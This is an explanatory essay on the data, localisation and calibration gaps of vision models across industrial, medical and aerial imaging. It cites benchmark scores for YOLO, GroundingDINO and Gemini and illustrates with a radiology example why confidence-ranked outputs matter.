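In industrial imaging, the main shortage seems to be labelled examples. A small YOLO detector scored 51.9 on industrial collections when trained on 10% of the training images, and 64.9 when trained on all of them. A factory that wants to find one kind of defect can photograph it many times, so it may not need a general model that recognises the defect from its name.

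The same detector needed more data for medical images, where its score rose from 31.5 with 10% of the images to 48.5 with all of them. Those data are private and require expert labels. Robicheaux and colleagues warn that they could not fully verify the medical labels, so even the highest scores may partly reflect labelling errors. A model also lacks expert concepts when it can't connect an acronym to a part of the body. It is harder to tell from a wrong diagnosis alone whether the model also lacks visual detail, because its encoder may lose a faint fracture, or the model may encode the fracture but fail to use it, as open VLMs did with visual information on simpler tasks. Researchers could check by asking the model to point to the abnormality before naming it.

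For aerial images, locating objects seems to be a bigger problem than identifying them. The collections average 16 labelled objects per image, and their categories include ordinary things seen from above. GroundingDINO, which was built to draw boxes around objects, scored 21.8 when given only the category names, while Gemini scored 8.4 despite its much broader training.

In professional work, models lack calibrated doubt more than they lack data. A model is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. GPT-6 Astra would have needed no expert concept to question an experiment in which 22% of the runs returned nothing. The same lack of doubt is a problem in medicine. Suppose a model reads 100 scans and gets 51 right. If it can identify the 40 it is surest of, and 38 of those are correct, a radiologist could concentrate on the other 60. But if it is equally confident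 about all 100, the radiologist has to check every one.
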